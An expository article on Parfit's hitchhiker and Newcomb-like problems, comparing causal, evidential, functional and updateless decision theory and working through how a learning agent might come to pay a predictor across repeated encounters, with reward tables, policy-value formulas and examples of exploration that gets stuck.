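# Learning to keep commitments when a predictor is met again and again: the repeated Parfit's hitchhiker and related problems

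## The hitchhiker's problem, and why repetition matters

Parfit's hitchhiker is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. A driver finds a man stranded in a desert and will take him to town only if the driver expects him to pay afterwards. Once the man is in town, paying costs him money and brings him nothing further, so a man who always does what is best for himself at the moment of choice will refuse. The driver foresees this and leaves him behind. The man would do better if he were someone who pays, but philosophers disagree about whether that makes paying rational.

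The problem belongs to a family in which a predictor, meaning anything that forecasts the agent's behaviour, uses its forecast to set the agent's situation or payoff. Most of the philosophical discussion concerns a single encounter in which the agent knows from the start how the predictor works. A smaller body of work, closer to learning theory, concerns repeated encounters in which the agent starts without this knowledge and sees only the outcome of each round. The question is whether it can learn to be the kind of agent that pays.

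### The story and its figures

Derek Parfit tells the story in the first person in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He offers the stranger a great reward for a rescue, but he can only promise it, because he cannot hand it over until they reach his home. Parfit stipulates that he is transparent, so a blush or a tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. He is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, giving up the reward would be worse for him, so he knows that he will not do it. The stranger can see this and drives off.

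Deciding in the desert to keep his promise would save the man, but Parfit argues that he cannot do so, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the man knows that he is never self-denying, he also knows that he will break the promise when the time comes. To get home, he would have to be disposed to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats dying in the desert as equivalent to losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town and detects lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose this means that the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, both for men who will pay and for men who will refuse. A man who will pay then loses, on average, 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. A man who will refuse loses, on average, 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

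The driver could predict far less accurately and the payer would still do better than the refuser. If the driver is right with probability *q*, the payer loses 1,000*q* + 1,000,000(1 − *q*) on average and the refuser loses 1,000,000*q*, so paying is the better disposition whenever *q* is above roughly 0.5003. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, likewise argued that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces is enough, provided the man values the change in his chance of survival at more than $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, called it a common misconception that such problems need a perfect predictor.

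### Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky and Soares trace the older companion case to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already filled the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. People who take only the opaque box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000. Yet taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box now holds.

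An important difference between the hitchhiker and Newcomb's agent is that the hitchhiker knows what was predicted when he chooses. He is standing at a cash machine in town, so the driver must have predicted that he would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that his position matches a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million before choosing. Many people who would pay the driver would still take both boxes in that variant. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is due to the framing, since only the hitchhiker is repaying someone who saved his life.

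### What four decision theories advise

A follower of causal decision theory judges an act by its effects. At the cash machine, he reasons that nothing he does now can put him back in the desert. Paying would cost him $1,000 and achieve nothing, so he keeps the money. He can foresee this while still in the desert, so he cannot honestly tell the driver that he will pay.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory judges an act by how good it would be to learn that he had performed it, given everything else he knows. He takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full. But once the hitchhiker is in town, he already knows that the driver rescued him, so paying would give him no further evidence about the rescue and would leave him $1,000 poorer. He would therefore also refuse to pay, and the driver, predicting this, leaves him in the desert.

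Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory as a replacement for both. Someone who follows it treats his choice as the output of a fixed procedure that takes in a situation and returns an act, and he asks which output would have the best results. The driver has in effect been working out what this same procedure returns. If the man imagines refusing to pay, he must also imagine that the driver foresaw the refusal and left him behind, so he pays. They compare the man and the driver's model of him to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer to a sum while the other's answer stays the same.

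An agent that follows updateless decision theory plans what to do in every situation it might meet, and does not revise the plan after observing which one it is in. As Yudkowsky describes it, the best plan is to pay $1,000 on observing "I am already in the city", and the calculation gives the same result after the man arrives. An agent that follows functional decision theory also pays. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in their preferred version of that theory, the agent also chooses a whole mapping from observations to acts.

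### Acts, policies and precommitment

The disagreement is partly about what the agent is choosing. An act is what he does on one occasion, such as paying this driver today. A policy gives the probability of each act in each situation, such as "when in town, pay with probability 1" or "when in town, pay with probability 0.9". If he compares acts once he is in town, refusing is worth $1,000 more than paying, but if he compares policies in the desert, before the driver decides, the policy of paying is worth $979,010 more than the policy of refusing, on the figures above.

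Precommitment lets people get the benefit of the better policy while still judging acts one at a time. Precommitting means settling a later act in advance, so that it happens even though there is no longer anything to gain from it when the moment comes. Followers of causal and evidential decision theory would both gladly precommit to paying if someone offered them the means in the desert. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes generalising this into one standing commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. At the cash machine, a person who has made this commitment still sees nothing to gain from paying, but pays because his earlier self would have bound him to it. According to the post, this yields the same conduct as functional decision theory without the claim that paying is rational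 at that moment.

Parfit would have accepted part of this. On the self-interest theory he was examining, it is rational for the stranded man to make himself trustworthy if he can, but still irrational for him to pay. To show that a theory can consistently have both implications, Parfit described a robber who enters a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats and torture no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence, such as inviting the robber to kill the children, is irrational. Parfit concluded that an act can be irrational even when it comes from a motive that it was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose.

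Yudkowsky and Soares reject that separation. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. In an online debate on the same issue, the blogger omnizoid granted that functional decision theory may describe the type of agent one wants to be, but called it a terrible account of what it is wise to do in a given situation. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, replied that what kind of agent to be and what to do are the same question. Academic philosophers have mostly not been persuaded by the theory. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published the report as *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the theory struggles to gain a hearing in the field and why Schwarz thinks it is wrong.

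Research on learning does not need to settle whether paying is rational. Parfit and his critics agree that a man who would pay fares better than one who would not, and a learner that improves from outcomes has only that difference to learn from.

### Where the agent's knowledge comes from

All these arguments assume that the agent already knows certain facts. Parfit's man knows that his face reveals his intentions, and Newcomb's agent knows the predictor's record. An agent that isn't told such facts has to infer them from experience. This is difficult because ten rescues, each followed by a payment, are equally consistent with a driver who reads faces and a kind driver who rescues everybody. With the kind driver, the man could have kept his money.

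Functional decision theory is especially demanding on this point, because an agent who follows it needs a map of everything that depends on the output of their own decision procedure, including other people's forecasts of it. The theory assumes the agent already has this map. Yudkowsky and Soares say that deriving one from observation and experiment is "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

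Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, argues in a comment under Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019) that the gap undermines the whole approach. Decision theorists assume that learning a model of the world can be separated from deciding how to act once one has it. They therefore start with a model of a certain form, such as a causal network, and argue about how to choose with it. But a model of a given form has meaning only together with a procedure for learning models of that form. Realistic agents have to learn everything they know, and learning normally takes a sequence of trials, so Kosoy would begin with the repeated problem.

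In the repeated Newcomb problem, a learner that observes only its choices and its winnings finds that the money is there when it takes one box. It therefore models taking one box as a cause of the money being there. No physical process runs in that direction, but nothing in the learner's experience contradicts the model, so the learner acts on it. Kosoy expects any reinforcement learning algorithm (a method that adjusts behaviour according to the rewards that follow) to end up taking one box for this reason, though what such learners actually converge to depends on the details of the predictor. If this is right, calling an agent "causal" is no longer enough to predict what it will do, because the agent learns from experience what to treat as a cause.

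An obvious reply is that these theories were built for one-shot cases. Schwarz observes that standard decision theory studies a single choice, while a separate branch, dynamic decision theory, deals with series of choices. Parfit's hitchhiker may meet only one driver, so advice that becomes reliable after a hundred rescues comes too late for him. Repetition can also change the problem. If paying today makes rescue tomorrow more likely, even a follower of causal decision theory has a reason to pay, and the original puzzle was about paying when no such reason exists. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, another researcher, Abram Demski, agreed with Kosoy that learning and deciding belong together but raised a version of this worry. If the agent expects to meet no more predictors, it has no future rewards to protect, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the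 opaque box empty.

The reply correctly describes what the theories are for, but it doesn't explain where the 99% comes from. A man who rightly trusts that figure on his only night in the desert must have got it from somewhere, perhaps from other people's reports or a lifetime of being caught lying, and both are records of earlier trials. One-shot theories specify what an agent should do given the figure, but not whether an agent could learn it, or whether trying to learn it would change what the predictor does.

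### Learning by trial

The basic method of learning from outcomes is easiest to see without a predictor. Suppose a man buys a loaf each morning from one of two bakeries, one on the corner and one at the station, and scores it out of ten. The corner bakery's loaves average 6 and the station's average 7, but he does not know this.

For each bakery he keeps an action value, which is his estimate of the reward that follows one act in one situation. Here the estimate is the average score so far. He can update it without storing the old scores. After the *n*th visit, he moves the estimate 1/*n* of the way toward the new score.

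Suppose his first loaf from the corner scores 7 and his first from the station, on a bad day, scores 4. If he always goes where his estimate is higher, he will keep going to the corner. This is exploitation, which means choosing the option he currently believes is best. His estimate for the corner settles near 6, which is accurate. His estimate for the station stays at 4, which is much too low, because he never goes back to correct it. He needs some exploration, which means trying an option to learn its value rather than because it looks best.

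Epsilon-greedy choice is a simple way to mix the two. With a small probability, written ε, he picks a bakery at random; otherwise he goes to the one with the higher estimate. Half of the random picks are the station, so if ε is 0.1, he goes there about one morning in twenty. Suppose the next two station loaves score 8 and 9. The estimate rises from 4 to 4 + (8 − 4)/2 = 6, and then to 6 + (9 − 6)/3 = 7. The station now has the higher estimate, so it becomes his usual bakery.

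Exploring lowers his long-run average from 7 to 6.95, because one morning in twenty he now ends up at the corner and eats a loaf that is, on average, one point worse. He can shrink this loss by lowering ε over time, for instance by setting it to 1/*t* on morning *t*. He then experiments less and less often, but he never stops, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A run of bad luck early on therefore cannot mislead him for good.

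This works because both bakeries are open to him every morning and the bread is the same no matter how likely he was to walk in. The hitchhiker has neither advantage. He can try paying or refusing only when he is in town, and he gets to town only when the driver expects him to pay.

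## Writing down the repeated problem

A man who dies in the desert learns nothing from it, so a repeated version of the problem has to let him survive. When the driver leaves him behind, he now spends a miserable night in the heat, gets home some other way, and breaks down again another day. The loss of his life becomes a large penalty, much as Yudkowsky and Soares priced it at $1,000,000, and he can meet the same choice any number of times. The rewards from here on are these:

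| What happens in the round | Reward |
|---|---|
| The driver leaves the man in the desert | −100 |
| The driver takes him to town and he pays | −1 |
| The driver takes him to town and he refuses | 0 |

Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, would not change which policy is best. A night in the desert is a hundred times as bad as paying, compared with a thousand times in the dollar version. The highest reward still goes to a man who gets the ride and keeps his money.

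To define a learning problem, we must specify the rewards and also what the driver reads, how accurately he reads it, what the man observes and remembers, how much weight he gives to later rounds, and how many rounds there are.

### What the driver reads

The man may decide by a random draw. Suppose he pays with probability 0.9. There are four kinds of driver he might meet:

- An act-reading driver foresees the act itself, including the result of the draw. If he is never wrong, he offers a ride on exactly the days when the man would pay.
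- A probability-reading driver knows the figure of 0.9 but not how the draw will fall.
- A code-reading driver has the man's decision procedure in the form of a program, which he analyses or runs as far as his own computing power allows.
- A record-reading driver knows only what the man has done on earlier occasions.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the difference between a predictor that reads acts and one that reads probabilities. One player sends a robot that picks each move with probability 1/3. An opponent who learns only these probabilities gains nothing from them, while an opponent who can foresee the robot's draw wins every game. If the robot's owner instead picks at random among three robots that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, an opponent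 who inspects the chosen robot learns its move, even if they can read only probabilities. A random draw therefore hides the move from a probability-reading predictor only if the draw happens after the prediction.

A driver who leaves the man behind never sees him pay or refuse, so the driver forecasts what the man would do if he were in town. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) applies the same condition to Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to take just one box on seeing the money.

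A driver who knows the man's probabilities can use them in different ways. In the standard case below, the driver offers a ride with probability *p* to a man who would pay with probability *p*. A driver who can read the man's code behaves this way if he runs the program once, with fresh random numbers, and offers a ride only when the copy pays.

### Accuracy, memory and time

An act-reading driver with accuracy *a* forecasts correctly with probability *a*, whether the man would pay or refuse. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparable figure, α, for a predictor that reads probabilities. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). This is equivalent to drawing a forecast from the agent's probabilities and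 reversing it with probability 1 − α. The result equals *p* when α is 1. When α is 0.5, it equals one half whatever the agent's policy. In the paper's example, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and one-boxing is best when α exceeds 0.55. The agent knows the payoffs and α from the start, so it has nothing to learn in this example.

The hitchhiker knows neither, and nobody tells him that the driver forecasts anything. He sees whether he got a ride, what he did in town if he reached it, and his reward. On days when the driver leaves him behind, he does not find out what would have happened in town.

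The man can remember these outcomes and change his policy in response. In the standard case, the driver remembers nothing and reads the man's current policy each day. This answers part of the worry that repetition changes the puzzle, because tomorrow's ride depends on the policy the driver reads tomorrow, not on whether the man pays today. If the driver reads the man's record instead, paying today does help, because it improves the record.

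The discount factor γ expresses how much the man cares about later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so with γ = 0 only the current reward counts. The horizon is the number of rounds. If the driver remembers nothing, the horizon affects only how long the man has to learn. But if the driver reads the man's record, a good record has no further use in a round the man knows is the last.

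### Newcomblike decision processes

The usual model of repeated choice in learning theory is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an act, and the state and act determine the probabilities of the reward and of the next state. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) generalises this model by letting those probabilities also depend directly on the agent's policy.

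The motivating example is a self-driving car. If the car chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. Careful driving then looks good because it prevents accidents and adds little to the journey time. But if the car is always careful and people know it, some of them cut in front of it, and the same careful driving leads to much longer journeys.

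A Newcomblike decision process consists of five things, (*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, γ):

- *S* is a finite set of states and *A* a finite set of acts. For a policy π, the probability of act *a* in state *s* is π(*a* | *s*).
- *T*(*s*, *a*, π) is the next state. It is random, and its probabilities may depend on the current state, the act and the policy.
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′, π) is the reward, where *s*′ is the next state. It may also be random, but it stays within fixed bounds.
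- γ is the discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1.

Removing π from *T* and *R* leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. Both functions are defined even for acts that the policy never takes, so we can ask what a man who always pays would earn by refusing.

Bell and colleagues write Newcomb's problem with a single state and two acts. Let *p* be the probability of taking one box. One-boxing then yields 10 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and two-boxing yields 15 with probability *p* and 5 otherwise. On average one-boxing earns 10*p* and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5, so two-boxing is better by 5 under any fixed policy. The policy as a whole earns

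*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. A perfect act-reading predictor would give the same average, because one-boxing would then always earn 10 and two-boxing 5. The two predictors differ only in the spread of rewards. An agent facing the act-reading one never receives 0 or 15.

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the act with some fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent those versions, since the chance of finding the money depends only on the act. They consider the version in which the predictor reads the agent's probabilities of choosing each act more realistic for AI systems, which can at least act pseudo-randomly even when others know their source code and hence their probabilities.

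The hitchhiker's problem needs two states, roadside and town, and two acts, pay and refuse. At the roadside the man has nothing to decide, so both acts have the same effect. He reaches town with probability π(pay | town) and otherwise stays at the roadside. This probability is the only part of the environment that depends on his policy. Staying at the roadside gives a reward of −100, and reaching town gives 0. In town, paying gives −1 and refusing gives 0, and either way the next round begins at the roadside.

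An act-reading driver does not fit this layout, because his decision at the roadside depends on a later act. One can still represent him by collapsing each round into a single step, in which the man picks "pay" or "refuse" and the reward follows. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, but the man now chooses before the driver decides, which lets the man precommit. The model of a record-reading driver also need not depend on the policy, provided the state includes the part of the record he reads.

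### What each policy earns

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and proposes a measure based on enforcing a single theory across a whole population. The corresponding measure for the hitchhiker is policy value, which is the average reward per round of a man who follows one policy throughout, with the driver responding to that policy. The calculations below apply it to the rewards above.

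Let *p* be the probability that the man pays when in town. The standard driver leaves him behind with probability 1 − *p*, at a cost of 100. With probability *p* the man reaches town, where he loses 1 with probability *p*. The policy value is

*V*(*p*) = −*p*² − 100(1 − *p*).

The value has slope 100 − 2*p*, which is positive for every *p* between 0 and 1, so it is highest at *p* = 1, where the man always pays and averages −1. If he always refuses, he averages −100. Yet once he is in town, refusing earns 1 more than paying under every policy, just as two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. The convergence theorems that Bell and colleagues prove for learners that value single acts depend on this gap.

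If the driver foresees the act without error, the formula becomes −*p* − 100(1 − *p*). The two drivers compare as follows:

| Probability of paying | Driver reads the probability | Driver reads the act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | −5.90 | −5.95 |
| 0.5 | −50.25 | −50.50 |
| 0 | −100.00 | −100.00 |

The difference is *p*(1 − *p*), the chance that a probability-reading driver takes the man to town on a day when he refuses. It is at most a quarter of a point, so the choice between these drivers hardly affects the averages. The choice has a much larger effect on what the man can experience, because with the act-reading driver he never refuses in town.

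The row for 0.95 also shows how exploring affects the average. An epsilon-greedy man with ε = 0.1 who has settled on paying still refuses about one time in twenty. This lowers his average from −1 to −5.90, because the driver responds to the chance of a refusal by leaving him behind on some days. The same habit lowered the average by a twentieth of a point for the man choosing between bakeries.

Now suppose that the act-reading driver is right only with probability *a*. A man who pays averages −*a* − 100(1 − *a*), since he pays only when the driver correctly expects him to. A man who refuses averages −100*a*. Paying wins when

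−*a* − 100 + 100*a* > −100*a*, that is, when *a* > 100/199 ≈ 0.5025.

In general, if being left in the desert means a loss of *L* and the payment is *c*, the threshold is *L*/(2*L* − *c*), which approaches one half as *L* grows relative to *c*. As with the dollar figures, the driver then needs to predict only slightly better than chance, but a learner would need a great many rounds to notice that paying slightly raises the chance of a ride.

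Whether always paying is best depends on how the driver uses his forecast. Suppose he runs the man's program three times and follows the majority. A man who pays with probability slightly below 1 will still almost always get a ride, and he does best by refusing to pay on about one in 600 visits to town. This gains him about a thousandth of a point per round over always paying. But if the driver learns the exact probability *p* that the man pays, and offers a ride whenever *p* is at least one half, the best policy is to pay exactly half the time, which averages −0.5.

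The same opening appears when the predictor is a self-interested player. In a trust game that Kovařík and colleagues analyse, Alice gains 20 if she trusts Bob's robot and it cooperates, loses 100 if she trusts it and it defects, and gets 0 if she walks away. Once she has paid to learn the robot's probabilities, she will trust it if it cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, or about 83%. Bob therefore has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more often than that. Alice can foresee that trusting such a robot would not recover the cost of the inspection, so in the only equilibrium she walks away. A Newcomblike decision process is more flexible than a game here, because its definition does not require the driver to respond in his own best interest.

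Bell and colleagues mostly assume that *T* and *R* are continuous in the policy, meaning that a small change in the agent's probabilities produces only a small change in the outcome. This guarantees that a best policy exists. If the driver offers a ride only when *p* is strictly above one half, there is no best policy, because the man wants *p* as close to one half as possible without reaching it, and he can always pick a closer value. They expect continuity to hold in many realistic cases. It may be infeasible to calculate exact probabilities from source code, but a predictor can always estimate them by running the code repeatedly, and the results of sampling change smoothly with the probabilities.

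They also note that the best policy can depend on where the agent starts, which never happens in an ordinary Markov decision process. For the hitchhiker, the two starting points differ only in whether his first ride has already happened. If he starts in town with γ = 0, he cares only about the next reward, which is −*p* on average, so his best policy is to refuse. If he starts at the roadside, paying is best for every γ.

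Some Newcomblike problems reward randomising, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy with no randomness. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death goes to whichever city it expects the agent to visit, and the agent earns 10 for being in the other one. Bell and colleagues let Death know only the agent's probabilities. An agent that stays in Damascus with probability *p* then averages 20*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 if it is certain to choose one city and 5 if it is equally likely to choose either.

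### Acts as evidence about a hidden state

A Newcomblike decision process describes how the world responds to the agent, but not what the agent believes. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) start from the agent's beliefs in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Their agent alternates between acting and observing over a fixed lifetime. Its model of the world includes a hidden state that can influence both its actions and its observations. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full. The agent's policy can use its entire history, whereas a policy in a Newcomblike decision process uses only the current state.

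Write *h* for the history so far, *a* for the next act, *e* for the next observation and *s* for the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues define three ways to predict *e*:

- Sequential action-evidential decision theory uses P(*e* | *h*, *a*). The agent treats its next act as evidence about the hidden state.
- Sequential policy-evidential decision theory uses P(*e* | *h*, *a*, the rest of the policy). The agent also treats everything it plans to do later as evidence.
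- Sequential causal decision theory averages P(*e* | *s*, *h*, *a*) over the hidden states, weighting each by P(*s* | *h*). The agent learns about the hidden state from its past acts but not from the act it is considering.

Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction as intervening on the next act, so there is no separate policy-causal theory.

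The two evidential theories lead to different choices in a problem about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to remove any infection, at a cost of 4. If it skips the doctor, it may meet a kitten and have to decide whether to pet it. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet the kitten and counts this plan as evidence that it is healthy, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and skips. The action-evidential agent does not yet count its plan as evidence, so it values skipping at about −4.3 and goes to the doctor.

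The closest case to the hitchhiker is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. With a predictor that errs 1% of the time, both evidential agents assign a value of $990,000 to not looking and then taking one box. The policy-evidential agent assigns the same value to looking and then taking one box, but it would not carry out this plan, because once it has seen the contents, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent will still follow when the time comes, so both evidential agents avoid looking. The hitchhiker cannot avoid learning the prediction, because arriving in town shows him what the driver predicted.

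In another version, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction is made. It values signing and then taking one box at $700,000, compared with $501,000 for its best plan without the contract. The evidential agents don't buy the contract because they would take one box without it.

This framework can express links between acts and outcomes that involve no predictor. In the parasite problem, nobody responds to the agent's policy, and changing the policy would not change who has the parasite. A Newcomblike decision process represents responses to policies, so it cannot naturally represent such a link.

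Everitt and colleagues show that one can replace the hidden state with ordinary chance without changing the probability of any observation. The evidential agents then behave as before, but the causal agent now agrees with the action-evidential one. The causal agent's choice therefore depends on a feature of the model that a learner cannot settle with any amount of observed data. Kosoy makes the similar point that a learner who sees only its choices and winnings will treat one-boxing as a cause of the money. Everitt and colleagues leave open how a modeller should decide what belongs in the hidden state. They also assume that the agent already has an accurate model, since their subject is planning.

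### Environments that can run the agent

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) treat an agent as a function π that takes a history and returns an act. An ordinary environment takes the history and returns the next reward and observation. An extended environment is a function μ(π, *h*) that takes the agent as well as the history, so it can calculate what the agent would do in any situation, including one that never arises.

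The hitchhiker's driver is easy to write in this form. At the roadside, after a history *h*, the environment computes what π would do if *h* continued with the observation "in town". If π would pay, the next observation is "in town", with reward 0. Otherwise, the next observation is the roadside, with reward −100.

Alexander and colleagues give a similar example. A button appears in a quarter of the rounds, and the agent earns 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. In the other rounds there is no button, and the agent earns 1 if it would not have pushed one and loses 1 if it would have. Always pushing averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per round, and never pushing averages −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5. Pushing is better once the button has appeared but is the worse policy overall, just like refusing to pay in town. Standard learning algorithms do badly on this problem.

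A Newcomblike decision process can handle both examples, because the environment needs only what the agent would do if its latest observation were different. According to Alexander and colleagues, that is essentially the limit of such processes. An extended environment can also depend on what the agent would do after histories it would never produce. A driver of this kind could base his decision on how a man who has always paid would behave after refusing a hundred times. Two men might then act identically in every situation they could reach and still be treated differently. Alexander and colleagues prove that this can happen, using two agents that always take the same action in practice but would act differently after a history that neither could bring about.

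The driver has to consult a copy of the man because he could not get this information by experiment. If he took the man to town, watched what he did and returned him to the desert to start again, the man would remember the trip and might behave differently.

The formal definition of extended environments covers only deterministic agents and environments, although the accompanying software allows randomness. An extended environment also receives the agent as a function rather than as a program, so it must treat two programs that always give the same answers identically. It therefore cannot represent a driver who carries only people whose programs are short enough for him to analyse.

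### Perfect prediction and random draws

The three frameworks treat a perfect predictor differently because no driver can be right 100% of the time unless the man always does the same thing in town or the driver has access to the man's random draw. Suppose the man pays with probability *p* and the driver must predict what he will do without any information about the draw. The driver does best by predicting the more likely act, which is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. For *p* = 0.9, that is 90%. If the driver instead runs a copy of the man with fresh random numbers, the copy agrees with the man with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², or 82%.

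Everitt and colleagues exclude perfect prediction. Their agents follow deterministic policies, but each agent's model must give every act a probability above zero whatever the hidden state. This is necessary because an evidential agent asks what would follow if it performed an act, and that question has no answer for an act with probability zero. Their Newcomb predictor therefore always has some chance of error. In a Newcomblike decision process, the outcome can depend on the policy's exact probabilities but not on which act is then drawn, so the driver can forecast every act correctly only if the policy in town is deterministic.

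The alternative is to let the driver see the random draw. MacDermott and colleagues suggest modelling a random policy as a deterministic one that takes a source of randomness as an additional observation. A man who pays unless a die shows six then follows a fixed rule, and anyone who knows the rule and the roll knows what he will do. Alexander and colleagues do something similar in software, where their agents can take random numbers from a shared list that the program generates in advance, so a copy with the same training acts exactly like the original. A driver with such a copy knows beforehand on which days the man will experiment with refusing.

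## Exploration that the predictor prevents

Suppose a man has been paying the driver for some weeks and begins to wonder whether the driver is kind enough to carry him anyway. To test this, he resolves to refuse once, the next time he is in town. If the driver reads acts and never errs, he foresees the refusal and leaves the man in the desert. The man has not been to town, so his resolution still stands the next day, and the driver leaves him behind again. As long as the man holds to the plan, he never gets the chance to carry it out, and he loses 100 a round instead of 1.

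This is stuck exploration, a planned experiment that never happens because the predictor foresees it and withholds the chance to carry it out. In the bakery example, deciding to try the station was enough to get a loaf there, but here the man's decision to try refusing stops him from trying it.

### Tying experiments to the calendar

The man's plan expires only when he carries it out. He can fix this by tying the experiment to a date. In advance, he chooses a pseudo-random function of time, a rule whose results look random but are the same whenever anyone calculates them. He uses it to mark about one day in ten. On a marked day he will refuse to pay if he reaches town, and on every other day he will pay. The driver still leaves him in the desert on marked days, but the plan lapses at midnight, and the next day he usually gets his ride. He averages 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−100) = −10.9, and he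 can bring this closer to −1 by marking fewer days as time goes on. An epsilon-greedy man who makes a fresh draw each day also avoids getting stuck, because yesterday's draw does not determine what he does today.

The calendar gets the man out of the desert, but it does not answer his question. After 1,000 days he has been to town about 900 times and paid every time. He has spent about 100 nights in the desert and has never once refused. Epsilon-greedy choice normally works because the learner tries every option again and again, so each estimate approaches the truth. This man chooses to refuse again and again without ever refusing. (A driver who knew only his probabilities would sometimes carry him on a marked day, and the experiment would then go ahead.)

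### How the starting estimate decides the outcome

Consider a learner who keeps one action value for paying in town and another for refusing in town, and updates them by averaging, as the man did with the bakeries. Each day he settles on the act with the higher value, except that on one day in ten he tries the other. Both values start at 0. The first time he pays, his value for paying drops to −1. Refusing now looks better, so he intends to refuse on 90% of days and the driver leaves him behind on all of them. On the remaining 10% he pays. His average is

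0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−1) = −90.1,

and it never improves. The losses of 100 do not change his mind, because they reach him at the roadside, where he has nothing to decide. He would revise his value for refusing only after refusing in town, which never happens.

Now suppose the value for refusing starts at −50. After one payment, the value for paying is −1, so the man settles on paying. He averages −10.9 while he keeps experimenting at the same rate. The outcome depends on whether the starting value for refusing is above or below −1.

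The accurate estimate is 0, because a man who refused in town would get 0 in that step. A man who holds the false estimate of −50 never finds out that it is wrong, yet he does about 79 points a round better than the man whose estimate is correct.

High starting values are a standard way to encourage exploration. If the man choosing between bakeries starts both estimates at ten out of ten, the first loaf from the corner disappoints him, so he tries the station. That disappoints him too, and he has now sampled both without planning to. The hitchhiker can likewise start both values at 0, the best reward available, and always follow the higher one. If he happens to pay first, his value for paying falls to −1, he switches to refusing, and he never sees the town again. Optimism helps a learner when acting on it leads to a disappointment that corrects the estimate. The hitchhiker is disappointed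 every night when the driver leaves him behind, but his value for refusing stays at 0.

Starting low works only while the driver makes no mistakes. Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time. The man who started at −50 intends to refuse on one day in ten, and on 1% of those days the driver wrongly carries him, so about once in 1,000 days he refuses in town and gets 0. Under the averaging rule, this first observation completely replaces the starting value. Refusing now looks better than paying, so he switches to refusing and from then on averages about −89.3. He is far worse off than before, even though his value for refusing in town is now correct.

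### Beliefs that play never tests

Game theorists have studied false beliefs that survive in a similar way. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a situation in which each player does what is best given his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. Beliefs about situations that never arise can stay wrong because no player sees evidence against them. A Nash equilibrium requires the players' beliefs to be exactly correct.

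In the hitchhiker's case, the first move is his choice of policy and the reply is the driver's decision whether to carry him. Suppose he always intends to refuse to pay, never experiments, and believes that the driver carries nobody. He then sees nothing to gain from becoming someone who pays, and the driver leaves him behind every day, as he expects. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because he would adopt a policy of paying if he knew how the driver would reply to it.

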